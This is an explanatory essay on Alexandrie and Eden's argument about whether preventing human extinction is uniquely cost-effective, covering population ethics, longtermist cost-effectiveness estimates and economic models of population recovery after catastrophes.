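# Gustav Alexandrie on population ethics and the priority of preventing human extinction

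## The case for putting extinction first

Gustav Alexandrie is a welfare economist who works on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's interests into a single ranking of outcomes. He was a predoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. His PhilPeople page lists him as a doctoral student in economics at the University of Zurich. One of his solo papers is about whether people who give extra weight to the worse off must sometimes oppose equality.

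Alexandrie's paper with Maya Eden, then an economist at Brandeis University, belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Many philosophers have held that a philanthropist who cares about all generations equally should put preventing human extinction before every other cause. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethics behind that view but dispute the demography. The institute issued their working paper in July 2023. The final version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, came out in August 2025 as chapter 20 of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), with the same premises and the same main figures.

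The change of title matters because "existential risk" can cover more than extinction risk, which is the risk that humanity ends. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential risk" for anything that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A permanent world dictatorship could qualify even if it killed nobody. So, arguably, could a disaster that permanently halved the human population. Alexandrie and Eden compare extinction with that kind of disaster, so under the old title a reader could have objected that preventing it is also existential risk mitigation. The new title avoids this objection and better fits the text, which was about extinction from the start.

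### Counting everyone, whenever they live

The argument for putting extinction first starts from two moral ideas. The first is totalism, or the total view, which holds that one population is better than another if its sum of welfare, over everyone who ever lives, is greater. On a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, ten people at welfare 8 have a total of 80, and twenty people at welfare 5 have a total of 100. A totalist prefers the twenty, although each of them is worse off than any of the ten. Totalism implies that adding a person with a good life makes the world better, and that the absence of people who could have had good lives is a loss.

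The other idea is a zero rate of pure time preference, which means giving welfare the same weight whenever it occurs. If the twenty people lived a thousand years from now, their total would still count as 100. Discounting welfare at 1% a year would divide that total by about 21,000, making it far smaller than the total for the ten people alive today.

This is compatible with discounting money. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years because people expect to be richer by then, and an extra pound benefits a richer person less. This reasoning does not apply to pain. They think that if you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, you should clearly save the two.

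Put the ideas together and the number of people still to come starts to dominate everything else.

### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

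If only people alive now count, the gap between no catastrophe and one that kills 99% of people is greater than the gap between that catastrophe and extinction. With a world population of eight billion, the first gap is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is another 80 million. Parfit nonetheless held that the second gap is greater, because the deaths of those last 80 million also prevent every later generation from existing. He pointed out that Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second.

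Parfit's ranking depends on the survivors rebuilding. If the 80 million grow back into billions within a few centuries or even a few thousand years, humanity loses only a small part of its future in the 99% catastrophe, but all of it in extinction. If the population stayed at 1% of its former path for good, the loss from the 99% catastrophe would be 99 times the additional loss from extinction, even in the long run. Parfit's comparison has nevertheless long influenced applied work, and Alexandrie and Eden find the same reasoning in published cost-effectiveness studies of asteroids, climate change and pandemics.

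### Safety before speed

Bostrom's essay starts from a different loss, the energy wasted in places nobody has settled. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large cluster of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives room for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second by which humanity delays settling the region. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is possible, Bostrom redoes the sum with ten billion biological humans around each star and still gets more than 10¹³ lives lost per second of delay. The inputs are guesses about technology that does not exist, and Bostrom relies only on the totals being enormous.

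Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Delaying space settlement would lose only a small fraction of the future that would be lost if settlement never happened. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. He therefore reckons that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years (1% of a billion usable years is ten million years). At that rate, setting civilization back by a thousand years does as much harm as adding one ten-thousandth of a percentage point to existential risk.

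This changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and that the absence of possible people is no loss. Extinction would then be bad because it would shorten existing lives, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He puts that loss in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, as a very large disaster that does not override every other concern.

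He then considers what follows if there is even a 1% chance that medical advances will let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars. The possible benefit to them is so large that extinction again becomes a much graver matter, but so does dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone with person-affecting views therefore has to weigh safety against faster technological progress, whereas a total utilitarian always picks safety.

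### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate how much safety a given sum of money would buy, which Bostrom never does. They consider the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future (about a hundred years from now onward), and does much more good then than in the near future.

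Greaves and MacAskill first need an expected number of future lives, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years would come to 10¹⁴. Settling the solar system could raise the number to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ with digital minds. The largest scenarios dominate the average even if they are unlikely. For example, a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the solar-system scenario would be enough to reach that figure. They recognise that some readers will not want the conclusion to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

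In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a critic of Greaves and MacAskill, questions how long humanity can expect to last. Many of the people most worried about extinction put the total risk near 20% per century. If it stayed there, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, however much room the galaxy had. To expect an astronomically large future, one has to give some real probability to the risk falling soon and then staying very low.

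The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity, and that early detection would cut this danger by 5%. Detection would therefore reduce extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. Multiplying the risk reduction by 10²⁴ lives and dividing by this cost gives about 300,000 lives saved per $100.

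These inputs come largely from *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* by Newberry (2021), who calls the 5% a placeholder and extrapolates the $1.2 billion from past spending. Newberry estimates that future detection work would cost under $1,800 per life saved, in a future of only 10¹⁴ lives. This cost is about 2,000 times lower than Greaves and MacAskill's result for a future of the same size, because Newberry omits the 1% and the 5% that Greaves and MacAskill's more careful calculation includes.

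For biosecurity, Greaves and MacAskill draw on Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century. The estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest estimates and take the geometric mean of the other two, which suits numbers of very different sizes, to reach 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that risk by 1% of its value, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Multiplying that reduction by 10²⁴ future lives and dividing by 2.5 billion, the number of $100 units in $250 billion, gives about 2 × 10⁸ lives per $100.

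Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the value of reducing the risk of catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, relying on judgement because they found no hard data. Their figure covers existential risk in the broad sense, including scenarios in which a bad regime or a machine with bad goals rules a very large population. They compare this with malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, counting only the near-term benefit.

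| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Biosecurity | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, bed nets come out slightly ahead of biosecurity and far ahead of asteroid detection. The two better-documented examples therefore depend on at least some chance that the future will contain far more lives than an Earth-bound population of today's size would produce in a million years. The 2025 volume includes a later version of Greaves and MacAskill's case, but Alexandrie and Eden's chapter in that volume still takes its comparison figures from the 2021 paper.

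### The long-run argument

These three arguments make different comparisons, though all of them appeal to the great number of possible future people and call for protecting humanity. Parfit compares extinction with smaller catastrophes, and Bostrom compares existential risk with delay. Greaves and MacAskill compare effects on the far future with effects on the near future, and their thesis could be true even if extinction deserved no special priority. For instance, they allow that bed nets might turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

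Alexandrie and Eden target Parfit's comparison. How it relates to Bostrom's depends on whether humanity recovers. If the survivors of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people rebuild, Bostrom can treat the catastrophe as a delay, which is a small loss by his exchange rate. That rate doesn't cover the permanent loss if they never rebuild.

Alexandrie and Eden restrict their reasoning to what they call population-affecting interventions, which are actions whose value comes mainly from changing how many people or years of life there are, rather than how well people live. Examples include providing bed nets, defending against asteroids, changing social norms about family size, and adding to the world's supply of natural resources. They then state what they call the long-run argument in two premises.

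- **P1.** The social value of a population-affecting intervention is roughly proportional to how much it raises the expected population in the long run.
- **P2.** An extra dollar of philanthropic money raises that long-run population more when it goes to reducing extinction risk than when it goes to any other population-affecting intervention.

If both are true, the extra dollar does most good when it goes to reducing extinction risk.

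P1 rests on two assumptions. *Generalized totalism* holds that social value increases linearly with the number of good lives, whenever people live them. *Astronomical stakes* holds that most expected lives lie in the far future and are good. If each good life adds the same amount of value and nearly all of them are still to come, an action's expected value depends almost entirely on how it affects the number of good lives in the long run.

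Someone with person-affecting views will reject the first assumption, and Thorstad's point about continuing risk bears on the second. But P1 does not require strict totalism. Alexandrie and Eden note that it also fits total prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare after giving extra weight to gains for the worse off. They cite Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas for the more surprising result that even judging a population by its average welfare leads, in practice, to recommendations close to the totalist's if enough other people exist whom the choice does not affect. Alexandrie and Eden mention the counterarguments but grant P1 for the rest of the paper.

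P2, the premise they attack, also rests on two assumptions. *Recovery* is the assumption that population returns to its former path after any catastrophe short of extinction, so smaller disasters do not affect long-run population. *Priority of saving lives* is the assumption that the cheapest way to raise long-run population is to save lives. The second is necessary because Recovery alone would not rule out other ways of adding people, such as permanently increasing farmland in a world where land limits population. Given both assumptions, the best intervention must save lives, and saving lives has a lasting effect on population only if it prevents extinction.

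The comparison between catastrophes requires only partial recovery, not full recovery. In a later summary of the chapter, Alexandrie says that preventing extinction takes priority over preventing a smaller catastrophe if the smaller one would destroy a lower percentage of future lives than of present ones.

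## Counting lives and measuring cost-effectiveness

Generalized totalism is the assumption that every good life adds the same amount of value, where a good life is one that contributes positively to social welfare. Total utilitarianism implies this assumption as long as the typical quality of life stays the same. So does total prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. For example, if a prioritarian takes the square root of each person's welfare, a new person at welfare 9 adds 3 to the total, compared with 9 under total utilitarianism. Neither amount depends on how many people already exist.

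Alexandrie and Eden do not defend this assumption, so they are writing for people who already accept it. Anyone else has to redo the calculations, and the results vary considerably between moral views.

Counting lives also leaves out how good they are. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines four futures: a long happy one, a middling one, extinction within a century, and a long future in which most people suffer without relief. A gift meant to secure the happy future also slightly raises the chance of the miserable one, because it might make the future long without making it happy. On plausible numbers, the gift still maximises expected value, but Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse donor would do better to hasten extinction. Alexandrie and Eden assume that far-future lives are good in expectation, which doesn't answer someone who rejects expected value.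 This worry is weaker when the choice is between catastrophes. If future lives are bad on balance, extinction prevents all of that misery and a permanent halving of the population prevents half of it, so extinction still has twice the effect.

### From a shared budget to a single ratio

For every risk they assessed, Greaves and MacAskill needed a probability, a cost and a guess at what the money would achieve. Alexandrie and Eden need none of these because they assume that governments have already done part of the work.

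In their model, the world's policymakers face several possible disasters and have a fixed budget for preventing them. They care about U, the expected number of current lives, scaled so that U₀ = 1 if no disaster happens. A disaster that kills a quarter of humanity leaves U at 0.75. Spending more on preventing disaster i lowers its probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, because policymakers fund the best opportunities first.

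Policymakers who want U to be as high as possible will keep moving money towards whichever disaster offers the best return. They stop when the last dollar does equal good everywhere:

Cᵢ′ × (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ, for every disaster i

Here Cᵢ′ is the change in the disaster's probability from one more dollar, and λ is the common return. Both terms on the left are negative, so λ is positive.

Now add a donor with too little money to disturb this balance, who cares about W, the expected number of all current and future lives, scaled in the same way. An extra dollar from this donor changes the probability by the same Cᵢ′, so it is worth Cᵢ′ × (Wᵢ − W₀). The policymakers' equation says that Cᵢ′ equals λ / (Uᵢ − U₀). Substituting gives:

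donor's benefit = λ × (Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀)

Since λ is the same for every disaster, only the fraction affects the ranking. The fraction, called the long-term value ratio, is the share of all lives lost divided by the share of current lives lost. Extinction reduces both U and W to zero, so its ratio is (0 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 1. A disaster that kills 25% of people and reduces the total number of lives by 5% has a ratio of (0.95 − 1) / (0.75 − 1) = 0.2. A dollar spent averting it does a fifth as much good as a dollar spent averting extinction.

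Suppose another billion dollars would cut the probability of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 of them in expectation. If the budget is balanced, another billion spent on the smaller disaster must also save 8,000 people in expectation. That disaster would kill only two billion, so the money must cut its probability by four in a million. The donor then compares cutting the chance of losing everything by one in a million with cutting the chance of losing 5% by four in a million, and the second is worth a fifth as much as the first.

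How far below 1 can the ratio fall? It approaches zero as the share of the future that comes after recovery approaches 100%. Pettigrew puts numbers on Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, supposing that the population recovers within a thousand years and then stays at ten billion for the rest of a billion years. The war costs just under 8,000 billion life-years out of 10 billion billion, which works out at a ratio of less than one in a million. If the same 99% were missing from every later generation, the ratio would be 1. Losses that grow over time push it above 1. (Alexandrie's online summary of the chapter swaps "higher" and "less" than 1 in one sentence, but its conclusion is right.)

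### If governments divide the money badly

The derivation assumes that policymakers optimise, which real governments may not do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the far future. If governments spend less than that analysis supports, the model's ranking doesn't change, because the model takes the total budget as given and a budget that is too small raises λ for every disaster alike. The ranking changes only if governments divide the money badly.

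Comparing two extinction risks is a simple way to check the division, although Alexandrie and Eden do not do it. Every extinction risk scores 1, so if policymakers had balanced their spending, a dollar spent on preventing asteroid impacts would do as much good as a dollar spent on preventing pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 300,000 lives per $100 for asteroid detection and 200 million for biosecurity, about 670 times as many. Those estimates are rough, and they are averages over large programmes, while the model uses the effect of the next dollar. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to fit the model, and a gap that large far exceeds the fivefold difference between a score of 0.2 and a score of 1.

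The ratio is still useful if the assumption fails. However governments spend, the long-run value of a dollar is proportional to the share of current lives it saves multiplied by the ratio, so the ratio can be adjusted for neglect. Suppose politicians neglect extinction because no voter has lived through one, and a billion dollars would cut its probability by five in a million instead of one in a million. Extinction's effective score rises from 1 to 5, and a smaller catastrophe could match it only if the proportional loss grew fivefold over time. Suppose instead that governments overspend on extinction, and another billion would cut its probability by only one in ten million. Its effective score falls to 0.1, below the 25% disaster's 0.2, even though humanity makes up most of the loss from that disaster. The degree to which extinction is neglected can therefore matter as much as whether populations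 recover.

The equation also does not hold for any risk on which policymakers spend nothing. If they spend nothing because even the first dollar would save more current lives elsewhere, the ratio overstates what a donor can achieve by funding work on that risk. Alexandrie and Eden give this warning about projects to speed up space settlement, which might do nothing for people now alive.

Policymakers may also care somewhat about the future. If the long-run loss made up half of their objective, the 25% disaster would count as a 15% loss to them instead of 25%, and its score would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. They would already have moved money towards preventing extinction, leaving less for the donor to correct. If they cared about the future as much as the donor does, every disaster would score 1.

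The model leaves out how governments might respond to the donor. If they withdrew a dollar from a cause for every dollar the donor put in, the choice of cause would make no difference. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that this may be less of a problem if the donor lobbies governments to move their own funds. The model also gives each risk a separate budget, although one dollar can reduce several risks at once.

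### Does value rise in a straight line?

Totalism helps Alexandrie and Eden's case because it makes value proportional to the number of lives, even though accepting it seems to concede the ethics entirely to their opponents. For example, a catastrophe that permanently halves the population eliminates half of current lives and half of all current and future lives, so it scores 1, the same as extinction.

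If value instead grows as the square root of the number of people, each additional person matters less than the one before. (The prioritarian's square root applied to each person's welfare, which left value proportional to numbers.) Half the population then provides √0.5, or 71%, of the value. The catastrophe removes 29% of the total and scores 0.29 / 0.5, or 0.59, while extinction removes everything and scores 1. Extinction regains its priority even though the population never recovers from the catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden do not discuss this case, but it follows from putting a different measure of value into their formula. Their conclusion therefore partly depends on totalism, so assuming it is more than a concession.

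The survivors' quality of life can also change the result, even for a total utilitarian. If the population is halved and the survivors' lives are permanently 20% worse, total welfare falls by 60% and the catastrophe's score is 1.2. If their lives are 20% better, total welfare falls by 40% and the score is 0.8.

Other moral views pull in different directions. The examples that follow apply the formula to views that Alexandrie and Eden do not work through.

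*Critical-level utilitarianism* subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a threshold of 3, a life at welfare 5 adds 2. Value still changes linearly with population size, so a permanent halving of the population scores 1 as long as future lives are above the threshold. If they are below it, extinction is an improvement on this view. The view also makes quality of life matter more. A fall in welfare from 5 to 4 removes a fifth of a person's welfare but half of what their life adds to the total.

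On a strict *person-affecting view* that counts only people alive today, W is the same as U and every disaster scores 1. Extinction loses its special priority because the donor and the policymakers want the same thing. But *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that fairly small reductions in the risk could still be highly cost-effective just by preventing early deaths.

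Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes people who want to prevent extinction for the sake of future lives from those who think humanity itself is valuable and worth conserving. Permanently halving humanity would destroy half of what the first group cares about, but perhaps nothing that matters to the second. If survival itself were worth a tenth as much as all the lives put together, extinction would score 1.1 and the halving 1. But if survival had a fixed value equal to that of a billion lives, it would be negligible next to 10²⁴ future lives. The second view therefore preserves the priority of preventing extinction only if the value of survival is on the same scale as that of the whole future.

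### Averages in a crowded universe

Average utilitarianism seems the view least suited to arguments from the number of future people. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people at welfare level 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers creating the new people if there are enough of them, but an average utilitarian never does, because no number of lives at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

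This changes when a large background population exists whatever we choose. Suppose that Z individuals have average welfare z, and we add n people at welfare w. The new average is (Zz + nw) / (Z + n). If n is tiny compared with Z, the average rises by roughly n(w − z) / Z, so adding twice as many people does about twice as much good. In practice, the average utilitarian behaves like a critical-level utilitarian whose threshold is the background's average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for average utilitarianism and for "variable value" views, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows. Several egalitarian views similarly come to agree with prioritarianism. One theory that discounts people's welfare by their rank is an exception, because it ends up giving infinite priority to the worse off.

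To judge whether the real background population is large enough, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex reduces this to about 10¹³. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years, without those weights, gives 5 × 10²⁰. For comparison, if ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ human lives.

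Tarsney and Thomas work out how much welfare the present generation should give up for safety. They assume ten billion people at welfare 1, a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2, a background population with average welfare 0, and a 50% chance of losing that future. The middle column below restates their results as the cut in risk that would justify a 2% loss of present welfare. The last column uses the same inputs to compare halving the future population with losing all of it, a comparison that is not in their paper.

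| View and background population | Cut in risk worth 2% of present welfare | Loss from halving the future, as a share of the loss from having none |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no background | 1 in 100 | 0.00001% |
| Average, 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 | 0.01% |
| Average, 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion | 50% |
| Critical-level (threshold 0), any background | 1 in a billion | 50% |

Tarsney and Thomas offer their result as support for the importance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the background population is 10²⁰ lives, their result also supports Alexandrie and Eden, because a permanent halving is then half as bad as losing everything, as it is for a totalist. The square-root example changes in the same way, since halving a future of 10¹⁷ people scores 0.9999 instead of 0.59 if 10²⁰ other lives count towards the total. But if the background population is only 10¹³, an average utilitarian should care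 a great deal about extinction and hardly at all about a permanent halving, which is the worst result for Alexandrie and Eden.

So the background population has to be much larger than humanity's future population, which is less likely if that future population is very large. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, all of Earth's past vertebrates are too few. Alien civilizations might be enough, since the universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, but Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in them than in the animals.

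An average utilitarian could reply that we should count only those whom our choices could affect, which excludes long-dead animals and unreachable aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also describe a case in which two people who hold this restricted view and know the same facts choose in turn, and end up with an outcome that both think is worse than one they could have had.

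### Alexandrie on adding up welfare

Alexandrie's solo work also deals with how to combine people's welfare, but it does not supply the missing defence of generalized totalism. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which two people face a choice between two options. The first is a coin toss that gives both of them welfare 4 or both of them welfare 100. The second gives one person 36 and the other 49 for certain. The first option always leaves them equal and gives each person 52 on average, so it seems clearly better. But a prioritarian who adds the square roots of their welfare levels and then averages over the coin toss gets 12 for the first option and 13 for the second, and so prefers the second, because giving extra weight to the worse off in this way also produces an aversion to risk.

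Alexandrie shows that prioritarians can avoid this result and still obey expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. They first convert each outcome into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average over the coin toss. The first option then scores 52 and the second 42.25. The method satisfies two standard axioms for comparing outcomes without risk. One is that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the recipient stays worse off. The other is that people unaffected by a choice should not influence the ranking.

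A drawback of the method is that it rules out two principles. One is Anteriority, which holds that two gambles are equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of welfare in both. The other makes society more cautious than individuals about risks that everyone shares equally. Alexandrie argues that neither is a core part of prioritarianism, but accepts that prioritarians may still want to keep them.

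All of this concerns a fixed number of people, and Alexandrie explicitly sets population ethics aside. The formula for converting outcomes divides by the number of people. If that number could vary, the formula would be one of the average-type views that Tarsney and Thomas study, on which doubling a population at the same level of welfare adds no value. If the result were multiplied by the number of people, doubling the population in this way would double the value. The paper gives no reason to prefer either version.

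Alexandrie's *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) is closer to totalism. It treats a person's lifetime well-being as the sum of their moment-to-moment utility, and derives classical utilitarianism from weak axioms of anonymity and dominance. Anonymity generally means that it does not matter who gets which level of welfare, and dominance means that an option is better if it is better in every relevant respect. According to the abstract, this derivation avoids the main ethical objections to earlier ones. The abstract does not mention populations of different sizes.

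In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) use weak dominance assumptions about risk and about individuals to derive general versions of the rule that society should maximise the expected sum of utilities. Their results cover both fixed and variable populations.

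## Whether population recovers after a catastrophe

Alexandrie uses the term "pure population shock" for a catastrophe that kills people but does little direct damage to capital or natural resources. If a pandemic of this kind killed half of humanity, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, so standard economic theory predicts higher wages and greater average wealth. Alexandrie and Eden cite the Black Death, after which ordinary people in late medieval Europe seem to have lived better, though historians disagree about how much better and how far the deaths explain it.

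Whether the population ever regains the half it lost depends on how many children these richer survivors have. Economists model that choice in several ways, with very different results.

### Three models of fertility

In the *social determinants model*, norms about ideal family size determine how many children couples have, and income hardly matters. If most couples wanted two children before the pandemic, most will still want two after it. The population may go on growing or shrinking, but it will always be half the size it would have been. Because the loss is permanent, the long-term value ratio is 1 for a shock of any size, as it is for extinction.

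The *Malthusian model* is named after Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798. A fixed supply of natural resources, such as farmland, limits the population, and people have more children when they can afford them. If a catastrophe leaves survivors with twice as much land per person, they and their descendants have large families until land per person returns to its earlier level. The population recovers fully, and the ratio is below 1, or close to zero if the future is long. Malthus thought population growth would stop only when people had barely enough to survive. Alexandrie and Eden use the name more broadly, for any model in which limited resources finally stop growth. In such a model, people could settle at a comfortable standard of living if they wanted few enough children.

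The third model comes from the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, and Alexandrie and Eden describe it as the workhorse for studying how economic conditions affect modern fertility. The *Barro-Becker model* has no fixed resource, because people can build more of every kind of capital. Higher income lets the survivors afford more children, but higher wages also mean that each hour spent on children costs more in lost pay. If this second effect is stronger, the survivors do not replace themselves and the population falls further.

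### The Barro-Becker calibration

Each person in generation t gets utility from their own consumption and from their children:

uₜ = cₜ^σ + α × nₜ^(1−ε) × uₜ₊₁

Here c is consumption, n is the number of children, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility each child can expect. The exponents σ and 1−ε lie between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of consumption and each extra child adds less than the one before. The parameter α sets how much parents care about having children. Because a child's utility depends on the grandchildren's, parents are in effect planning for the whole family line.

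They face this budget constraint:

wₜ + (1 + rₜ)kₜ = cₜ + nₜ(a(1 + g)ᵗ + bwₜ) + nₜkₜ₊₁

The left side contains the wage w and the inherited capital k with its return r. The right side contains the parent's own consumption, the cost of raising n children, and the capital each child will inherit. Raising a child takes an amount of goods a, which grows with technology at rate g, and a fraction b of the parent's working time, worth b times the wage.

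Alexandrie and Eden use periods of 25 years and assume no technological progress (g = 0), on the hypothesis that new ideas eventually become so hard to find that knowledge stops growing. They set b at 0.16, meaning each child takes up 16% of a parent's working time. Capital earns a third of income, so doubling capital per worker raises wages by about 26% if hours stay the same. They choose α to keep the population constant when there is no catastrophe.

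In this calibration, the population partly recovers from shocks that kill less than about 13% of people, but keeps shrinking after larger ones. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4, for a shock of roughly 35%, according to a summary of the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. Multiplying the two figures gives a long-run loss of more than 80%, so the survivors' descendants would eventually number less than a third of the survivors. The population in the model does not then recover, because once capital per head returns to its normal level, people go back to having just enough children to replace themselves, whatever size the population has reached.

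The pandemic that kills half of humanity also falls in the range where losses grow. Its ratio cannot exceed 2, because a higher ratio would mean losing more than the whole future. For a shock that kills 99%, the maximum is 1.01, so amplification hardly matters in the catastrophes closest to extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that there could be catastrophes with a ratio above 1, and they warn readers against drawing any stronger conclusion from the calibration. The warning is justified, because a handful of parameters is weak evidence that people made richer by a disaster would then have so few children that their population fell by two-thirds.

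A donor also cannot pay to prevent only the catastrophes that kill 35% of the population. The online summary of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* objects that pandemic preparedness makes mild epidemics, catastrophic pandemics and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. The value of a donation is therefore an average over many severities, which is lower than the peak value at 35%. The same is true of money meant to prevent extinction, so the objection narrows the gap between the two kinds of spending without settling which is better.

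### Losing the factories as well

Suppose a nuclear war kills half the people and destroys half the capital. Alexandrie calls this an all-factor shock, one that destroys people and the other factors of production in equal proportion. Under constant returns to scale, halving both workers and capital halves output. Output per worker then depends only on capital per worker, which the war has not changed, so wages and wealth per head stay the same. This result requires constant returns to scale but no calibration.

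Parents in these models decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, regardless of how many other people there are. They therefore have as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population remains half of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1.

This result is much more robust than the 35% peak, but it depends on what happens to natural resources. In the Malthusian model, a war that kills half the population and destroys cities but spares farmland leaves each survivor with twice as much land, so the population grows back. Alexandrie states in a later summary of the chapter that for the loss to last in all three models, natural resources must also shrink by half. Wars destroy factories more easily than land. Climate change could do lasting damage to land, but it would be a coincidence if it reduced population, capital and resources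 by the same proportion.

Alexandrie and Eden also leave out the effect of population on innovation, and they call this omission an important caveat. Half as many people would probably produce fewer new ideas. In a working paper listed by the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin, Eden and Kevin Kuruc weigh this loss against the benefit of sharing resources among fewer people. Their calibration suggests that larger populations have higher incomes per head in the long run. If so, the nuclear war would halve the population and eventually lower income per head, so total welfare would fall by more than half.

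Kuruc's *Population, Ideas and the Speed of History*, also on the list, complicates this. In growth models driven by ideas, a smaller population goes through the same events more slowly. This could greatly affect the ratio, although Kuruc does not discuss that in the abstract. If humanity is going to end because of something it invents, half as many people might take twice as long to invent it, and just as many people might live before then. A permanent halving of the population would then barely reduce the total number of lives. The same reasoning does not apply to asteroids, because they are no less frequent when fewer people are alive.

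### Parfit's ranking without recovery

If the population never recovers, Parfit's ranking is backwards, because a catastrophe that kills 99% of people eliminates 99% of the future, while going from there to extinction eliminates only the last 1%.

Preventing extinction can take priority with less recovery than Parfit's ranking needs to be correct. Let s be the share of the future that still happens after the 99% catastrophe. Going from no catastrophe to the 99% catastrophe loses 1 − s of the future, and going from there to extinction loses s, so Parfit is right if s is more than a half. But the ratio for the 99% catastrophe is (1 − s) / 0.99, which is below 1 if s is more than 1%. If the population recovers to a tenth of its former path and stays there, Parfit's ranking is badly wrong, but the ratio is 0.91, so a dollar still does slightly more good if spent on preventing extinction.

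The speed of recovery matters surprisingly little. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at the charity research group CEARCH, estimates that at the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, a world of one billion people would take about 2,000 years to reach eight billion. At the same rate, 80 million survivors would need around 4,400 years, which is less than half a percent of a million-year future. Even if the risk of extinction were 1% per century, which gives humanity about 10,000 more years on average, a recovery this slow would reduce the expected number of future lives by only about 30%.

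### What low fertility suggests

Modern evidence counts against the Malthusian model. Since the industrial revolution, fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, whereas the model predicts that it would rise. *Population After a Catastrophe* points to Canada and Australia, which have abundant resources but too few births to replace their populations, while much poorer Nigeria has about five children per woman. Ip (2025), in *The Depopulation Bomb*, reports a United Nations estimate of 2.25 children per woman worldwide in 2024, the lowest on record and barely above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

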